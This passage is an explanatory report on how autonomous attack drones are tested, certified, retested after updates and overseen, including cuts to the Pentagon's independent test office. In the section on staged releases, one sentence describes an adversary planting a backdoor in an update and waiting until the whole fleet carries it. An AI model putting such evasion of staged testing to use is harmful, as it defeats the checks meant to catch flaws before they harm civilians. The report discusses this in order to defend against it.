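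A conclusion can be less certain than each of the claims that support it. If each of the four claims were 95 percent likely to be true, and their errors were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 81 percent. According to the guidebook, overall confidence in an assurance case is difficult to calculate, and these percentages would themselves be judgements.

The programme should give the table to the red team, which can start with the defeaters in it and then look for any that the writers missed. An enemy could also stop the drones without making the main claim false, by setting off the alarm on every flight so that every warhead stays disarmed. The programme therefore needs a second claim about how often the drone completes its mission under attack. It also needs a third claim about what the drone strikes inside the boundary, for which the evidence is still mostly flight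 tests and red-team searches.

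## Deciding to field the weapon and testing it again afterwards

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for crews to use the drone. Approving it for every mission would be too broad, because 300 clean flights over desert don't show how it would perform in a snowy town. But a flat refusal would keep crews from using it even for the missions it has proved able to do.

### Approval for one task at a time

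The Department of Defense guidebook recommends task-based certification. Testers judge whether a weapon can perform particular tasks in the surroundings where crews will use it, instead of checking it against a list of separate requirements. The guidebook compares this to human training, in which people earn permission for harder work step by step. An invented approval for the imagined drone might read:

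| Task | Place | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search and report, without a warhead | Desert and farmland | Approved |
| Strike a vehicle that the crew has selected | Desert | Approved |
| Select and strike armoured vehicles by itself | Desert with no civilian traffic | Approved for six months |
| Select and strike armoured vehicles by itself | Near villages | Withheld |

The crew can start using the drone for the first three tasks while testers work on the fourth. This should appeal even to people who think the Pentagon tests too much.

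Testers break each task into smaller ones, but a drone that navigates well and recognises tanks well may still fail when it has to do both under jamming, so approval should be based on tests of whole missions. The guidebook also recommends that certification standards evolve as autonomy and test methods improve. That makes sense when the tests get harder, but a programme in a hurry could use it as an excuse to relax a standard that its weapon can't meet. Someone outside the programme should have to agree to the change.

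The guidebook suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a weapon will be ready for its next task. If repairs cut the drone's wrong attacks from 16 to 8 to 4 per 1,000 test missions over three months, extending the curve gives an estimate of 2 for the next month. But the guidebook warns that most such models ignore changes in the environment, and an enemy's new trick is such a change. Russian jamming of the Excalibur shell in Ukraine was one example.

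### Who accepts the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and repairs. The guidebook tells programmes to document how much risk they will tolerate, and which behaviour is acceptable, before they deploy the weapon. Organisational roles, including who should accept the residual risk, are outside its scope.

A useful record would have a separate entry for each known risk, giving the likely harm, why the risk was accepted, which official accepted it and when that acceptance expires. It is better for one official to sign than five, because each of the five can assume that another has read the annex. A programme manager could reasonably accept the risk of losing some drones, but a senior official who answers for the operation should decide whether to accept a risk of killing civilians.

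That official should see numbers of events as well as rates. For example, a drone at the 1 percent upper limit from 300 clean flights would make about ten wrong attacks in 1,000 missions. In the earlier invented tests, slow spoofing led to three wrong engagements in 40 flights, and at that rate there would be about 15 in 200 spoofed missions. Where nobody has tested a condition, the entry should read "unknown", not "low".

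The record should also list the conditions for withdrawing approval, agreed before anyone has a reason to dispute them. For the drone, these might be a strike outside the boundary, the capture of an intact drone, or twice as many position alarms as in testing. An officer who does not depend on the programme should be able to withdraw approval when any of these conditions is met.

An enemy may also learn the conditions for suspending the weapon's approval. If a single wrong strike grounds the whole fleet, an enemy could ground it by staging one. Narrowing the approval is safer than withdrawing it. After a wrong strike, the drones could go back to attacking only vehicles that their crews have selected while investigators find the cause.

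### Changes that call for new tests

Each kind of change weakens a different part of the evidence:

| Change | Results that no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New recognition model | Everything about recognising targets | All the deceptions, with and without real targets, and a new red-team search |
| Other software update | Whatever depends on the changed code | Old attacks, the update procedure and a sample of flights |
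| New sensor | Target recognition, and fallback behaviour when a sensor fails | Flights with each sensor switched off, and combined deceptions |
| New theatre | Failure rates from other terrain, weather and traffic | Flights in similar country, among local types of civilian vehicle |
| New enemy method | Any claim to resist attacks of that kind | The method itself and several variations on it |

A new theatre and a new enemy method are the easiest changes to miss because the drone stays the same. When a brigade moves from a desert to a river delta, for example, engineers have no reason to file a change request. The unit that moves the drones, or the intelligence officer who reports the new method, therefore needs a way to start a retest.

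### Weekly updates and a six-week test

Suppose the drone's contractor issues an update every week and a full test takes six weeks. If one team does all the testing and always starts its next test on the newest version, only one update in six gets a full test of its own. A repair issued a week after a test begins waits five weeks for the next test to start and six for it to finish, or 11 weeks in all. A repair issued just as a test begins waits six weeks. Six teams working in parallel could test every version, but each repair would still be delayed by six weeks.

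In the invented flights described earlier, strong jamming cut the share of missions that hit the right target from 85 to about 28 percent. If crews fly 100 missions a week and an update would fully fix the problem, each week of that delay means nearly 60 fewer hits.

A partial retest could take one week. It might repeat every old attack in simulation, fly a few missions, and check the parts of the software that changed. In a staged release, 50 drones would then use the new version for two weeks before the other 950 receive it. To compare the methods, suppose that each update has a 2 percent chance of introducing a dangerous flaw, which is about one flaw a year. Suppose also that a full test catches 90 percent of these flaws, a partial test catches 60 percent, and the staged release catches half of those that the partial test missed:

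| Approach | Wait for a repair | Flaws caught before the whole fleet has them | Flaws that reach the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retest | 6 to 11 weeks | 90% | One in about 10 years |
| Partial retest | 1 week | 60% | One in about 2½ years |
| Partial retest and staged release | 3 weeks | 80% | One in about 5 years |

All these percentages are invented, and a real programme would have trouble measuring them. The figure for staged release probably overstates its benefit. If a flaw causes a wrong attack on one mission in 200, 100 trial missions have only a 39 percent chance of revealing it. An enemy who has planted a backdoor, or who notices that only a few drones have changed, can wait to attack until the whole fleet has the update.

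Phone companies also release software in stages, but a flawed weapon update could kill civilians before anyone notices the flaw. During the trial, crews should therefore approve every strike by the 50 drones, or the new model should run alongside the old one and only record what it would have attacked.

The team can also keep running full six-week tests alongside the partial retests. If a partial retest misses a flaw, the next full test will probably find it after the drones have carried it for five to ten weeks. That is a long delay in a war, but it is much better than never finding the flaw.

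How much to retest depends on what has changed. A radio repair that can't affect targeting could be fielded after a partial retest, while a new recognition model should have a full one. Contractors will be tempted to describe every change as minor, so the rule needs a trigger they can't dispute. If the hash of the model file differs from the approved one, the model has changed and must be fully retested.

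### Red teams and records after fielding

According to the guidebook, future autonomous systems will probably need testing even after the military has accepted them. Their uses are often too complex to test completely beforehand, and many of the worst failures are very rare. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 missions will happen every 100 days on average in a fleet that flies 100 missions a day, but it will probably never happen in a programme of 300 test flights.

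The guidebook recommends monitoring the fielded system continuously through data logs, telemetry and users' comments, testing it regularly in realistic and difficult scenarios, and having red teams attack it. According to the guidebook, this work takes people and money, can disrupt operations, and creates a store of sensitive data that somebody has to protect.

Monitoring an expendable drone is harder than the guidebook's general advice suggests. The drone destroys its own log when it hits something, and if its link is jammed, it can't send the log back first. Crews will hear about a dramatic failure, but they may never learn that a drone destroyed a lorry instead of a tank. The programme could use a second drone to film a random sample of strikes and compare the footage with the intended targets.

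Red teams can take a few drones from ordinary storage every month, without warning the unit. They may find old software, shared passwords or signs of tampering that the contractor's carefully prepared test drones would not show. The teams should also receive the newest enemy decoys and jamming recordings.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office

This work needs people who can tell a programme that its weapon isn't ready. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to do that, partly because soldiers in Vietnam had received M16 rifles that jammed. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces.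 By September 2025 the number of posts had risen to 45.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff had more programmes to follow, some in unfamiliar fields. Stopping a support contract cut off access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified work harder.

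Military Times reports some details that matter particularly for autonomous weapons: the staff named electronic warfare as a gap in their expertise, and the office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. However, the office protected some capacity and filled new cyber and space units faster than most others. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but the cuts do not account for the whole drop because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended.

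The list covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster buying route that the armed services might well use for a cheap drone. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some legally required tests.

GAO identified a risk that bad weapons could reach troops, but it did not confirm a case. Much of its evidence on the cuts' effects comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But the missing data and the shorter list don't depend on their opinions, and the Pentagon has offered little in reply. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

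In the defence policy act for 2026, Congress barred the defence secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported in August that opening the collection now requires a Defense Department access card.

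According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon's reason for wanting to hide test results is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This concern is serious because one sentence about a radio flaw may be harmless alone, but software can compare it in minutes with contracts, photographs and 25 years of earlier findings.

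The removal came too late to protect the old reports, though, because any interested government has had years to copy them. The files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has published its own archive. Secrecy could protect future reports better, but POGO points out that federal law requires an unclassified annual report and requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. A defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public.

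Congress may settle the question. The U.S. House of Representatives released a draft defence bill on 8 December with a section on the test office, and the section's heading includes the "availability of annual reports". In the June version, as listed by Bill Sponsor, the heading covered only the office's deputy directors, so lawmakers seem to have added the subject after the links disappeared.

Without the reports, outsiders can no longer check figures such as the share of weapons that testers judged survivable, or see which networks were off-limits to a red team. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what testers did, what they could not test and whether the weapon passed, but keep the working details of each flaw secret. This would make it harder for programmes to use legitimate secrecy to conceal weak testing.

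### Whether the new command will test weapons

The Autonomous Warfare Command has no announced testing role. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth wants it to link troops with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. As Vincent later described it, the mission in the planners' memo of 30 November covers building and sustaining uncrewed weapons but does not mention testing them.

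That could change. In June, before Hegseth's announcement, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a separate proposal for a robotics command with special authorities over testing, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* said the authorities go together with guardrails. Under the memo, the new command's powers must be discussed with Congress by 31 December, and if no legislation follows, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

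A command that flies these weapons every day would be a good place to run trials, and its soldiers would think of tricks that engineers miss. But it would be a mistake to let the command judge the results alone, because its success will depend on how quickly it fields the same weapons. DOT&E could set the pass marks and review the data, while the command supplies the drones, crews and test site.

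### The dispute over speed

In November 2025 Hegseth said that the Pentagon intended to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", Military Times reported. He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failures while developing and buying weapons so that troops face less danger in battle. A drone can't protect anyone while it is still being tested. If it is cheap, losing a few to a flaw matters little, and engineers learn something from each flight against a real enemy that they couldn't learn on a test range. They can then apply the fix to every other drone.

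The opposing argument is that updating a drone doesn't undo the harm it has already done to people. A shared flaw can also disable a whole fleet at the start of a war, before anyone has written a fix. A 2,000-dollar drone can make a mistake as terrible as an expensive one can, so its low price justifies accepting lost drones but not wrongful strikes. Learning from use also works only for failures that somebody notices.

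The war in Ukraine offers good evidence that weapons need to change quickly. Excalibur's decline took months, about as long as two or three full test cycles in the example above. The false reconnect command that brought down Russian drones worked only for a time. Ukraine's National Guard has switched largely to fibre-optic drones. Hegseth, quoted by Vincent, draws the lesson that the United States needs a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt".

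The same evidence also partly supports the opposing view. Excalibur shells all relied on GPS, so Russian jamming weakened all of them. Fibre-optic cable required a new design, and an overnight update could not have added it to a radio-controlled drone. Most of the drones in these examples also had pilots who could notice that something looked wrong, which makes fast changes less dangerous.

The clearest warning about wrongful deaths is the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine believes that Russia is testing such drones in combat, so the civilians may have died because Russia was still learning how the drones perform. But nobody has shown that longer tests would have prevented the crash. A comparison of thoroughly tested autonomous weapons with hastily fielded ones would settle the dispute, and the evidence from Ukraine doesn't include one.

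Testing may also cause less delay than its critics assume. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments found it did not unduly delay weapons programmes. Weekly drone updates are a harder case, however, because a six-week test that would be short for a new fighter jet is far too long for them. An earlier report, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), recommended involving testers sooner, testing in repeated short rounds and using detailed digital copies of weapons. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren and Norcross, it had carried out none of them by 12 August 2026.

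The case for speed is strongest where a failure would mean only the loss of a drone. A fix against jamming should reach crews within days, even if it sometimes makes a drone crash in an empty field. A change to what the drone may attack, or to where it may attack without a crew's approval, can wait for the full test, because an error could harm people on the ground and a later update can't undo that.
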